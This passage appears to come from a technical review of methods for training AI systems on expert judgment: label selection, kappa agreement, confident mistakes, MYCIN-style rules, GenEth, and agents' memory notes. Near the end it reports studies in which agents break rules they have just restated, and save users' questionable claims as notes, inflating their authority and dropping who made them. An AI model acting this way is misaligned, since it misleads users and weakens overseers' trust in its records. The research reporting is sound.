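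Another rule, which DADAgger used, picks the cases on which several models disagree. In *Active Learning for Crowd-Sourced Databases* (2012), each model learns from a different random sample of the existing labels. If seven out of ten models classify a message as urgent, the estimated chance that it is urgent is 70%. But the samples all come from the same labels, so the models share any gaps in those labels, and the rule skips cases that all the models get wrong in the same way.

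Selection by coverage divides the pool into groups of similar cases and takes some from each. This includes rare groups but also uses labels on groups that the system already handles well. A 2025 report from Brookings, a US research institute, describes a method that reduces this waste. An algorithm grouped offensive social media posts by similarity, and a second model looked for posts that the system was probably answering badly. With random selection, the system's error rate was 52% for posts aimed at people of colour, which were rare in the data. The new method cut this to 30% and raised overall accuracy from 65.0% to 75.8%, with the same amount of training data. A stronger language model, used in place of a human expert, helped to label the difficult posts.

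Researchers disagree about which pairs of outputs experts should compare. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are the most informative because their outcomes are the hardest to predict. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) prefers pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. The two approaches may suit different purposes, since a near-tie can refine a reward model's scores, while a large difference gives the language model a clearer example of what to do and what to avoid. Human experts are also likely to be least consistent on near-ties. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an expert who sees two outputs as equally good picks between them at random.

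### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

To find out whether well-chosen labels improve a system, researchers compare its judgments with the experts'. The percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading when nearly all cases have the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance.

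Suppose two judges each flag 5% of 1,000 advertisements and agree on 92% of them. If both flagged ads at random, they would both flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the ads and both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%. Kappa is therefore

(0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16.

The raw counts show why it is so low. Each judge flags 50 ads, but only 10 of these are the same.

### Google's advertising-safety study

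Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google used human experts to train models that detect unwanted ads. The procedure combines uncertainty with coverage:

1. A language model reads a description of the unwanted content, such as clickbait, and labels a large pool of ads. Fewer than 1% of real ads are clickbait, and at this stage the model misses many of them.
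2. An algorithm sorts the ads labelled as clickbait into groups of similar ads, and does the same separately for those labelled as harmless. Where two groups with opposite labels overlap, the model may be confusing them.
3. Within each overlap, the algorithm finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have opposite labels, and sends them to the experts. If there are too many, it gives priority to pairs that cover more of the pool.
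4. Developers fine-tune the model on some of the experts' labels and test it on the rest.
5. The cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

Google tested this on two tasks with models of 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. For comparison, it trained the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. The experts supplied about 450 training labels for the simpler task and 250 for the harder one, plus 150 to 250 more for testing. All figures below are kappa values.

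| Agreement with experts | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Google describes the larger model's improvement as 55–65%, which is a relative gain (0.38 is 65% higher than 0.23). The model stopped improving after five or six rounds, well short of the experts' agreement with each other. On the harder task, it reached only about half their level. The smaller model hardly improved, although it matched its earlier performance with a tiny fraction of the data. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, for which Krause and Chang give no kappa values.

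The study shows that a few hundred expert labels can be worth more than 100,000 from a crowd. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the cases well, because experts also replaced crowdworkers, and about 40% of the ads in the final expert set were examples of the unwanted content, compared with 5% in the crowd's. The study did not train a model on expert labels for randomly chosen ads, which would have separated these effects. Krause and Chang report that labels need a kappa above about 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, which suggests that the quality of the experts' labels mattered a great deal.

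Google also tested the models on ads that the same procedure had selected. The kappa of 0.38 was for borderline ads, and the model may do better on ordinary ones. The test also can't reveal mistakes in parts of the pool that the procedure never searched.

### Sending people only the hard comparisons

In several projects from 2025 and 2026, an AI model labels most of the training data and people label the rest. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's version. GPT-4o first labels every comparison, and a reward model trains on those labels. An algorithm then ranks the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's labels. Strong agreement suggests that a label is right. The algorithm reverses the labels with which the reward model strongly disagrees, and people check the doubtful cases ranked just above them. The reward model then trains again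 on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels.

The researchers tested the method on the conversations that Bai and colleagues had collected and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o's labels matched the reference labels for 74.7% of the conversation comparisons and 78.8% of the summary comparisons. When humans labeled 6% and 7% of these comparisons, respectively, the reward model reached 89.6% and 88.0%. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the resulting language models to a version that had not trained on comparisons.

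| Labels used in training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random cases | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for selected cases | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every case | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the cases was not enough by itself. The researchers also counted each human label four times and left out AI labels of doubtful quality. Accuracy on conversations started at 75.0%. After five rounds, it was 87.7% with these two steps and 75.8% without them.

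The saving of 93–94% is probably optimistic. The "human" answers in the experiment came from existing datasets. The researchers had also trained a reward model on all of those answers and reversed the 20–25% that it disagreed with, because they considered many of the original answers mistaken. This left answers that a reward model could predict well, which made the task easier than it may be with real experts, who may be less predictable.

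In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) choose both which answers to collect and whom to collect them from. An AI model predicts what each person would prefer, and the person's own answers replace some of the predictions. With their method, collecting 20% of the answers achieved 75–86% of the improvement from collecting them all, compared with 40–49% when answers were chosen by entropy. Choosing by entropy also did little for the people whose preferences the AI predicted worst. For the worst-served 10%, it made the training labels hardly more accurate than random selection did. The people were synthetic profiles with synthetic preferences, so the experiment shows how selection can distribute benefits but not how much real effort it would save.

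Other experiments have found little or no benefit. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four small language models on comparisons of their own latest outputs, with AI judges in place of people. One method chose prompts by entropy and then picked pairs with a large predicted difference, and the other chose pairs at random. Models trained with the first method won no more often in later comparisons, and each round took about 20 times as long. The first method did prevent some training runs from collapsing, mainly with the weakest model. Ye and Benton found no benefit from selecting which outputs to critique.

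Selection probably matters most when useful cases are rare or a system still has much to learn. In the Google study, a random sample of 1,000 ads would have contained fewer than ten examples of clickbait. But when a model compares its own latest outputs, it may learn something from almost any pair. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CoAct*, found a similar pattern using GPT-5 as the stand-in expert. After four rounds of training on school mathematics, the results of five selection methods were 9 percentage points apart for a weak model, but only 1.3 points apart for one that already solved 88% of the problems. Selection can also help with narrower questions. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, needed fewer comparisons to identify the best AI model for each task when they used uncertainty to choose the comparisons.

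### Confident mistakes

Like DADAgger, any system that asks only when it is unsure will miss its confident mistakes. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. It can separate the training pictures by colour alone, so it confidently labels a white dog as a cat. Active learning would ask the expert about pictures near the boundary between the dog and cat colours, and a white dog is far from it. Google's ad procedure has a similar gap, because a clickbait ad that closely resembles harmless ads and no flagged ones would never reach the experts.

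Language models make such mistakes too. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had models answer each factual question 15 more times and looked for errors where every answer had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. The researchers then tested whether entropy across the repeated answers could separate wrong answers from right ones. Their score was the probability that a random wrong answer looks more uncertain than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one model on science questions, the score was 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for consistent ones. Some failure on consistent errors is inevitable, because an answer that never varies has the same low entropy whether it is right or wrong.

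Those models date from 2024, and newer ones often reason at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) isolated the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same models. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on a mathematics test, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made errors much less common, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. Because the remaining mistakes match more often, they are harder to detect by repeating the question. In one model, a higher answer probability predicted correct answers with reasoning off but errors with it on.

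### Ways to find confident mistakes

#### Random audits

The simplest remedy is to have experts check some confident cases at random. Suppose a system is confident about 9,000 of its drafts and 2% of these are wrong. Choosing only uncertain cases for review would miss all 180 mistakes. If clinicians check 300 of the drafts at random, they can expect to find about six mistakes. That is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but it leaves about 174 mistakes undiscovered. An audit of this size can also miss rare problems. If one kind of message accounts for nine of the 9,000 drafts, the chance that the audit includes at least one of them is 26%.

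In *RLTHF*, people audit fewer than 0.1% of the comparisons, drawn from those where the reward model agrees most strongly with the AI labels. The audit is meant to catch a major mismatch between the AI's judgment and the user's. No such mismatch occurred in the experiments, so they don't show whether such a small sample would reveal one.

#### Searching for unfamiliar cases

An algorithm can also look for confident mistakes directly. Lakkaraju and colleagues divided the cases the model was confident about into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and obtained the true label for one case from each group. The algorithm then returned more often to groups where it had found mistakes, while still trying the others. In a test with cat and dog pictures, it used many of its label requests on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and soon avoided white cats. For the number of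 labels it used, it found more mistakes than checking random cases, the most uncertain cases or the pictures least like the training data.

The method works only if mistakes occur in clusters that the available features can identify. It also counts any prediction above 65% as confident. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021) notes that a search can then appear successful by finding errors that were bound to exist. Among 100 predictions made with 90% confidence, about ten should be wrong. A search has found a real blind spot only if it finds clearly more errors than the confidence levels imply.

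*CoAct* applies a similar idea to language models. It takes the questions on which a model's answers mostly agree and sends the expert those that differ most from questions it has already confirmed the model can answer. The model's answers to these questions were wrong 83–87% of the time, compared with 70–74% when the researchers chose the least consistent answers from the same set, and less often still when they chose at random. But the model was weak, solving fewer than half of the problems on every test, and the method worked best when answers counted as consistent if only about half of them agreed. A strong model's confident mistakes may be much harder to find this way.

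#### Asking a different model

Models from different developers often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one model's consistent errors were also consistent errors for a larger model from another company. Combining signals from inside both models improved detection of consistent errors in every test.

Ding and colleagues build this idea into their selection rule. If *p* is the probability that the system gives to an answer and *m* is the average probability from three other models, the expected error is

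*m*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *m*)*p*²

When the system is completely unsure, *p* is 0.5 and the expected error is 0.25. If the system is 95% confident but the other models put the probability at 20%, the expected error rises to 0.72, so this case goes to the expert first. Ranking by entropy would have put it behind the unsure case. If the other models also say 95%, the expected error is 0.05 and the expert doesn't see the case, even if all the models are wrong. Models could easily share an error on questions of value if developers have trained them on similar data towards similar standards. Tan and colleagues tested only questions with factual answers.

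#### Asking people to propose cases

Experts can also write or find cases that they expect the system to get wrong. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost introduced this approach in 2011 in *Beat the Machine*, which challenged paid workers to find a model's unknown errors. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, an algorithm finds a simple rule that approximates the model's confident predictions, and workers then try to think of counterexamples. For example, most people could quickly think of a white dog if told that a classifier seems to treat white animals as cats.

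The cases that people find can also improve the system. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024), crowdworkers or a language model identified blind spots, and the researchers generated training examples that matched them. Retraining on these examples reduced the number of confident mistakes.

These projects relied on crowdworkers and language models, so they don't measure how much expert knowledge would add. It could add a lot in medicine, where a harmless-looking message may describe something serious. A clinician could write a message in which a patient mentions slight calf pain a week after surgery, a possible sign of a blood clot, and check whether the system treats it as routine.

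## Turning an expert's explanations into explicit rules

An expert who finds a mistake can often explain it, and the explanation may apply to many cases the expert will never see. Developers can train a model on such explanations, as Ye and Benton did with written critiques. They can also store each explanation as an explicit rule that people can read, edit and delete. Storing expert knowledge as rules dates from the 1970s.

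### Correcting a medical program

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a companion program that let a physician correct the rules without writing code.

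In the published session, MYCIN had concluded that a patient with bacteria in the blood probably had *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and named two bacteria that MYCIN had missed, *Klebsiella* and a type of *Proteus*. TEIRESIAS began with the wrong answer and displayed the rule behind it, Rule 184. In plain words:

> If the organism's category is unknown, and it is a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen, there is weak evidence (0.3) that it is *Pseudomonas*.

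The expert accepted the rule but thought its first condition should have failed, because MYCIN should have concluded that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that could have led to this conclusion and marked the condition that had failed in each. One rule was for infections caught in hospital and the other for meningitis in young babies. The expert judged both rules correct and thought neither should have applied to this patient, so a rule had to be missing.

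The expert typed in the rule that if the infection was a primary bacteraemia (an infection of the blood itself) and the sample came from a normally sterile site, there was strong evidence (0.8) for the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS interpreted text mainly by matching keywords, and it turned these two conditions into four. The word "infection" led it to add a condition that the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and "sites" led it to add another that the organism did not normally live at that site. The expert deleted both additions.

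TEIRESIAS also compared the new rule with existing ones on the same subject. Most rules that included the infection and the site of the sample also included where the organism had entered the body, so the program suggested adding this patient's point of entry, the digestive tract. The expert agreed and typed a reason for the new rule, and TEIRESIAS ran the case again. The new rule corrected all three errors. MYCIN could now identify the organism's family, so Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule that depended on the family identified *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

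The session is a demonstration, not a test with physicians. Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule and every reference to it, and the program's records list Davis as the replacement's author.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Davis's main idea was that experts find it easier to explain a particular mistake than to list everything they know. The method assumes that MYCIN's way of reasoning is sound, so any fault must lie in its rules. It also assumes that experts can understand this reasoning well enough to see what went wrong and to express their own knowledge in the same form. Davis thought they would need only an annotated example of a rule and a short account of how MYCIN works backwards from a possible conclusion to the evidence for it.

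*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on how the MYCIN team built its rules, reports that experts writing rules sometimes needed to know more about the rest of the system than the team had expected. Some needed to see similar rules when writing a new one, largely because they found certainty factors hard to choose. Experts sometimes also had to consider how MYCIN combined its rules, because they needed to know what effect a new rule would have on the whole diagnosis.

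Getting expertise into a program was so slow that researchers called it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. For most of MYCIN's development, experts told a knowledge engineer which rules to change, and the engineer rewrote them, reran old cases and brought any new problems back to the expert. The expert then tried new cases until another one failed, and the cycle began again. The engineer knew far less medicine than the expert, so misunderstandings were common. Much of the expert's knowledge had also never been put into words.

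TEIRESIAS was meant to shorten this cycle. The team considered it a highly successful experiment and reused much of its code, but the specialists who worked on MYCIN never used the complete program routinely.

### Learning principles from ethicists

MYCIN's rules dealt with medical facts, but Anderson and Anderson (2014) applied a similar idea to ethics with a program called GenEth. Ethicists judged particular cases, and the program searched for a general principle that fitted their judgments, so they did not have to write one themselves. Philosophers dispute whether ethicists are moral experts, but Anderson and Anderson expected ethicists to agree on many everyday cases and argued that machines should not make decisions in cases where ethicists disagree.

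GenEth uses five terms:

- A **feature** is something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm or respect for a person's autonomy. A whole number gives its degree, which is positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent.
- A **duty** is an obligation to maximise or minimise a feature. Its value is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates it.
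- An **action** is a list of these values, one for each duty.
- A **case** compares two actions. GenEth subtracts the values of the worse action from those of the better one.
- A **principle** is one or more clauses, each of which sets minimum differences. One action is preferable to another if the comparison meets every minimum in at least one clause.

#### Two driving cases

Suppose a car can take control from its driver. The ethicist names three features worth maximising: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. The numbers in the table follow that order.

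| Situation | Car takes control | Driver keeps control | Better action | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | Driver keeps control | (0, 0, 2) |
| The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | Car takes control | (0, 2, −2) |

GenEth also reverses each case to get an example of the wrong choice, which for the first case is (0, 0, −2). The program starts with the loosest possible principle, in which every minimum is −2, and raises the minimums until the principle rejects all the wrong choices. After the first case, it only has to raise the minimum for autonomy to −1, which rules out the wrong choice's autonomy difference of −2 but still allows the right choice's difference of 2.

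The second case doesn't fit this principle, because the right choice now has an autonomy difference of −2. GenEth therefore raises the minimum for staying in lane as well and adds a second clause. An action is now preferable if either

- its lane difference is at least −1 and its autonomy difference is at least −1, or
- its lane difference is at least 1.

The first case satisfies the first clause, and the second case satisfies the second clause. The reversed cases, (0, 0, −2) and (0, −2, 2), satisfy neither. In effect, the rule says that the car should take over if that would keep it in lane better, and otherwise leave the driver in control.

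#### What a contradiction reveals

In a later case in the paper, a person is standing in front of the car. The driver can't change lanes and hasn't begun to brake, so the ethicist wants the car to take control. With only the three features above, this case would be represented as (0, 0, −2), the same values that represent the wrong choice in the first case. The same values can't represent both a right and a wrong choice, so unless one of the judgments was mistaken, the ethicist has to name a difference between the two situations. The ethicist does this by adding a new feature, preventing imminent harm to people. Taking control scores 1 on this feature and leaving the driver in control scores −1, so the two cases no longer have the same values.

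Sometimes a finer scale is enough to separate cases that an expert judges differently. Suppose an ethicist would let a driver continue slightly over the speed limit but would take control from a driver going far over it. If speeding can only be scored −1, both drivers get the same score. Scoring the faster driver −2 distinguishes them.

GenEth produced a principle with five clauses from all six of the paper's driving cases. For example, the principle lets the car stop a driver from speeding, but not if the driver is taking a passenger to hospital. It works on scores that people have entered, so a real car would need some other way to recognise such situations and score them correctly.

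#### The test with five ethicists

Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medicine, and whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment. The ethicists agreed with GenEth's principles on 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with them on every question.

These figures probably overstate how well the principles handle new cases. About 60% of the questions came from the cases GenEth had learned from, and the paper doesn't give separate results for the rest. The one ethicist who agreed with every answer also worked on the project. Without that person, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85%. The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, where a system's mistakes could matter a great deal.

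### Defining a value through conversation

GenEth needs someone who can name the relevant features and score them. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) presents Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a system designed to help people find the features through conversation. It learns what one person means by a value. The researchers recruited participants at their university and did not select them for expertise.

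In the first study, 21 people defined "respectful" behaviour for a character that picks apples in a simple simulated world. Four characters each own an orchard, and all can walk anywhere. The conversation went like this:

1. The system showed a few varied examples of behaviour, and the participant explained whether each was respectful.
2. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, guessed which features mattered to the participant, such as staying in one's own orchard. It also suggested others, such as picking up litter.
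3. The participant corrected the guess and could go back and revise earlier answers.
4. The system asked about an example it was unsure how to judge.
5. The conversation became part of a prompt, with which the language model judged new behaviour on the participant's behalf.

The resulting reward model consists largely of readable explanations. In a second study, nine people used the system to define how a self-driving car should choose between two groups of people or animals in an unavoidable accident. The table shows how often each method matched a participant's own judgments. Guessing would score about 50% in both studies.

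| Method | Respect | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with first explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Language model with the full conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the participant's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The extra conversation helped in both studies, but its advantage over training depended on how much participants agreed. They used 12 features to judge respect, and only two participants used the same set. One feature was whether another character had done the same first, which for some people made it respectful to enter that character's orchard. Pooling labels from people with such different definitions gave results no better than chance.

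People agreed more about the car dilemmas, and the trained networks did clearly better on them. The networks also required less of each participant's time, since 30 labels took about 7 minutes at the average pace, compared with 18 minutes for the conversation.

Several participants changed their definition of respect after reading the system's suggestions. They labelled the test examples after the conversation, so the results can't show how much the system uncovered their views and how much it shaped them. Blair and colleagues also did not train an agent with the reward model.

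### Storing corrections as notes

Today's language models can turn an expert's ordinary sentences into a rule, which removes much of the translation work that slowed the MYCIN team. After a correction, many AI agents now write a note about what to do differently. On later tasks, they look for relevant notes and add them to their prompts. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same.

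*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) tested this with another AI model in place of the expert. This evaluator judged an agent's writing by criteria the agent couldn't see and gave written feedback. The agent turned each comment into a general principle, such as preferring images that blend the senses, and saved it in a text file with a descriptive name. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote eight files over a sequence of 12 mixed tasks. Its average score was 0.78 with feedback and notes, compared with 0.52 without either.

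#### Whether agents follow their notes

An agent can find the right note and still not act on it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo et al., 2026) studied this using two months of one person's real corrections to coding agents. It tested six models on new tasks that called for 29 of that person's preferences, such as cleaning up temporary files, without stating those preferences in the instructions.

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
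|---|---|
| No notes | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by a standard memory tool | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, plus checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it, so TellOnce attaches a check to a rule where it can. The check may be a short program or a question for another language model, and the agent has to revise work that fails. In larger tests, AI models played the users. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one preference in 55.5% of its answers when it had the relevant rules only as text, and in 39.2% with the full system. On travel planning, where the text alone worked well, the rate fell only from 14.1% to 12.6%.

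*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found a similar gap on difficult tasks. The agent retrieved notes containing the correct information in 55 episodes but acted on it in only 30 of them.

#### Corrections from human experts

Some AI systems learn rules from experts. *TSAssistant* (2026) describes an agent that drafts safety assessments for new drug targets. Experts' corrections gradually adapt the agent's searches and prompts to their team's conventions.

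In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of experts' explanations at a US supercomputing centre. The centre has an AI assistant for its users, and a second system diagnoses why the assistant's poor answers went wrong, for example because the documentation lacked the information or the assistant failed to find it. Three scientists reviewed these diagnoses, corrected the wrong ones and explained why, and a fourth settled disagreements. When an error recurred, a reviewer proposed one change to the rules or prompts and specified in advance which cases should improve and which should stay the same.

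The researchers accepted three changes and rejected nine. The system's agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 out of 150 cases. Nine of the 15 additional matches came from letting an AI judge overrule the rules in certain situations, and the other six from revised criteria. On the 52 cases not used to design the changes, agreement rose from 35 to 40. This gain is encouraging but uncertain, since rewording a prompt without changing its meaning altered 9 to 11 of 171 diagnoses. Most of the rejected changes were meant to alter a judgment without giving the system new evidence, so an expert's explanation seems to help most when it also identifies what the system should look at.

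#### Deciding where a note applies

A correction is usually about one case, and the agent has to decide how far to extend it. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, one eye doctor shortened the fasting time before cataract surgery from six hours to two. An agent that recorded only that patients should fast for two hours could give dangerous advice to someone about to have a general anaesthetic.

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) stores every rule with conditions for when to use it and when to avoid it. The agent would use the fasting note for cataract surgery under local anaesthetic and avoid it for any operation under general anaesthetic. In an example from *COUNTERMEM* (2026), an agent searches a database for people over 18 when the user wanted people aged at least 18. The agent can store the correction, but it must not apply it when a later user asks for people strictly above 18.

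TellOnce can apply a rule to every task or to a single project, and it doesn't activate a correction whose scope is unclear. That is a sensible default in medicine, where clinicians can explain what they meant a correction to cover.

#### Conflicts between notes

An expert's new correction may contradict an old one. EMYCIN, a general version of MYCIN, compared each new rule with existing ones and warned the expert if two rules with the same conditions led to conflicting conclusions. It also warned them if two rules reached the same conclusion and one applied in every case the other covered. Such checks are easy to automate when rules have a fixed form, but when the rules are notes in ordinary language, a model has to judge whether two notes conflict.

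*Auto-Dreamer* (2026) reproduces the instructions that an earlier system, ExpeL, gave to its model. The model could agree with an existing rule, edit it, remove it if it contradicted or duplicated another, or add a new one. The instructions included no way to tell which of two contradictory rules was right. TellOnce keeps an old requirement unless the user explicitly withdraws it, and always gives the user's current instructions priority over stored rules. This works for one person who has changed their mind, but if two clinicians disagree, the more recent correction isn't necessarily the better one.

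Developers can also put rules in a fixed order and have the system use only the first one that applies. The supercomputing centre's system has 28 rules ordered this way. It checks for technical outages first, so that it doesn't attribute a failed answer to the language model when a server outage caused it.

#### Notes that are wrong or out of date

Notes can also preserve mistakes. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had scripted users make questionable claims to personal AI agents, such as that it is never right to throw belongings away. When the agents later answered related questions in a new conversation, they relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it as a note and 35.6% of runs where they hadn't. Agents may be more likely to save claims that would have influenced them anyway, but the difference was still 28 percentage points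 among runs of the same task.

In 38.8% of runs, the agents recorded a user's claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance as an established fact. In 25.0%, they left out who had made the claim, which a hospital would need to know to distinguish a surgeon's correction from a patient's guess. Reliance on saved claims also rose from 17.8% to 43.4% in answers on unrelated subjects.

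Mao and colleagues then tried to undo the damage with one of the models. In one of the two agent systems, the failure rate on related questions fell from 36.3% without correction to 33.6% when the user took back the claim in conversation, and to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to fix the note. Telling the agent to treat all its notes as unverified lowered the rate to 27.8%, but this might also make an agent less likely to follow good corrections from experts.

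A correct note can become wrong without anyone contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect this. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The user never mentions cycling again, but the assistant should no longer plan a cycle commute. The best model tested, from early 2026, handled 55.2% of such questions correctly. Models often accepted an outdated assumption in the question, for example when a user asked for a bicycle maintenance plan and gave riding every day as the reason.

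The scenarios were about users' lives rather than experts' corrections, but similar problems could easily arise at work. If a hospital started using general anaesthetic for some cataract operations, the announcement might not mention fasting, and the two-hour note would become unsafe for those patients. *PACMI* (2026) argues that agents should record which notes depend on which facts. It also recommends keeping outdated notes as history, because they may still explain past decisions.

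### Explicit rules compared with trained weights

People can inspect an explicit rule and find out where it came from. MYCIN's records listed each rule's author, date and reason, and the patient whose case had prompted it. In GenEth, people can trace every clause to the cases behind it. Experts can also review rules before a system uses them. In *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), two experts reviewed the same eight rules that a language model had proposed for a software problem. Both approved the same six. One expert rewrote the remaining two, and the other marked them as uncertain. Both sets of rules led to the same number of top-ranked results.

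Nobody can read an expert's correction in a model's weights. The method of Liu, Xu and colleagues finds training comparisons that may explain a bad reply, but this evidence is indirect. People can read an explicit rule, but reading it doesn't show them whether the system will follow it. The coding agents broke their rules nearly half the time.

Deleting a rule takes effect immediately and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. To remove a lesson from trained weights, developers have to retrain the model or make it unlearn the lesson, and then check that nothing else has changed. But deleting one rule may not be enough. Davis had to remove both the rule and every reference to it, and an agent may have copied a mistaken claim into several notes. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, the agents' notes still contained about three quarters of the saved claims after two requests to correct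 or delete them. A person who edits the files directly could be more thorough.

A rule can apply to cases that the expert never saw, but only if the system recognises that the rule's conditions hold. Training can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words. Blair and colleagues found that conversation worked better for respect, while trained networks worked better for the car dilemmas. In Ye and Benton's story-writing experiment, which used an AI model as the expert, fine-tuning a reward model on critiques worked much better than turning them into rubrics.

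Rules also seem to convey preferences more easily than skill. When TellOnce learned from feedback on 60 software tasks, the quality score of GPT-5.6 Sol's first attempts at new tasks rose only from 37.0 to 38.6. Explicit rules therefore work well for storing corrections that fit in a sentence, such as a fasting time and the operations it applies to. They are less suitable for judgments that experts make reliably but struggle to explain.

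## Disagreement and bias in a small pool of experts

A system that learns from experts also learns their mistakes and biases, whether developers store the experts' corrections as rules or train on them. In a small pool, one person's habits can noticeably affect the result. Collecting more judgments, adding more experts and choosing different experts each reduce a different kind of error, so developers need to know which kind they have.

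### Three sources of error

Suppose a hospital wants to know how good its system's drafts are on average. It asks several clinicians to score drafts from 0 to 100, and each clinician scores a different set. The average can be wrong for three reasons:

- Single scores contain random noise. A clinician might give a draft 70 in the morning and the same draft 55 after a long shift. The scores also depend on which drafts the clinician happens to receive.
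- Clinicians differ from each other in lasting ways. One may be stricter than the rest on every draft.
- The whole pool may share a slant. If all the clinicians work where lawsuits are common, they may all want more warnings than patients do.

If *n* clinicians judge *m* drafts each, the expected squared error of the average is

*b*² + *s*²/*n* + *w*²/(*nm*)

where *b* is the shared slant, *s* is the standard deviation of the lasting differences between clinicians, and *w* is the standard deviation of one clinician's scores around that clinician's own average. The formula assumes that the hospital picks the clinicians at random from those it could recruit.

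The table uses *s* = 10 and *w* = 20 and omits *b*. The typical error is the square root of the sum of the two middle columns.

| Pool | *s*²/*n* | *w*²/(*nm*) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 clinicians, 200 drafts each | 20 | 0.4 | 4.5 points |
| 5 clinicians, 400 drafts each | 20 | 0.2 | 4.5 points |
| 10 clinicians, 100 drafts each | 10 | 0.4 | 3.2 points |

Doubling the number of scores each clinician gives barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 1,000 scores over twice as many clinicians reduces it by nearly a third. Neither change affects *b*. With a shared slant of 5 points, the first pool's typical error would be 6.7, and adding clinicians with the same slant could not bring it below 5. Measures of agreement can't detect such a slant because they only compare the experts with each other.

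Noise matters much more for a single draft. If five clinicians each score it once, *m* is 1 and the typical error is 10 points, most of it from noise.

### How often experts disagree

#### Physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models handle conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for its 5,000 conversations. OpenAI also had physicians grade replies against some of the criteria, and reported 55–75% agreement between the physicians.

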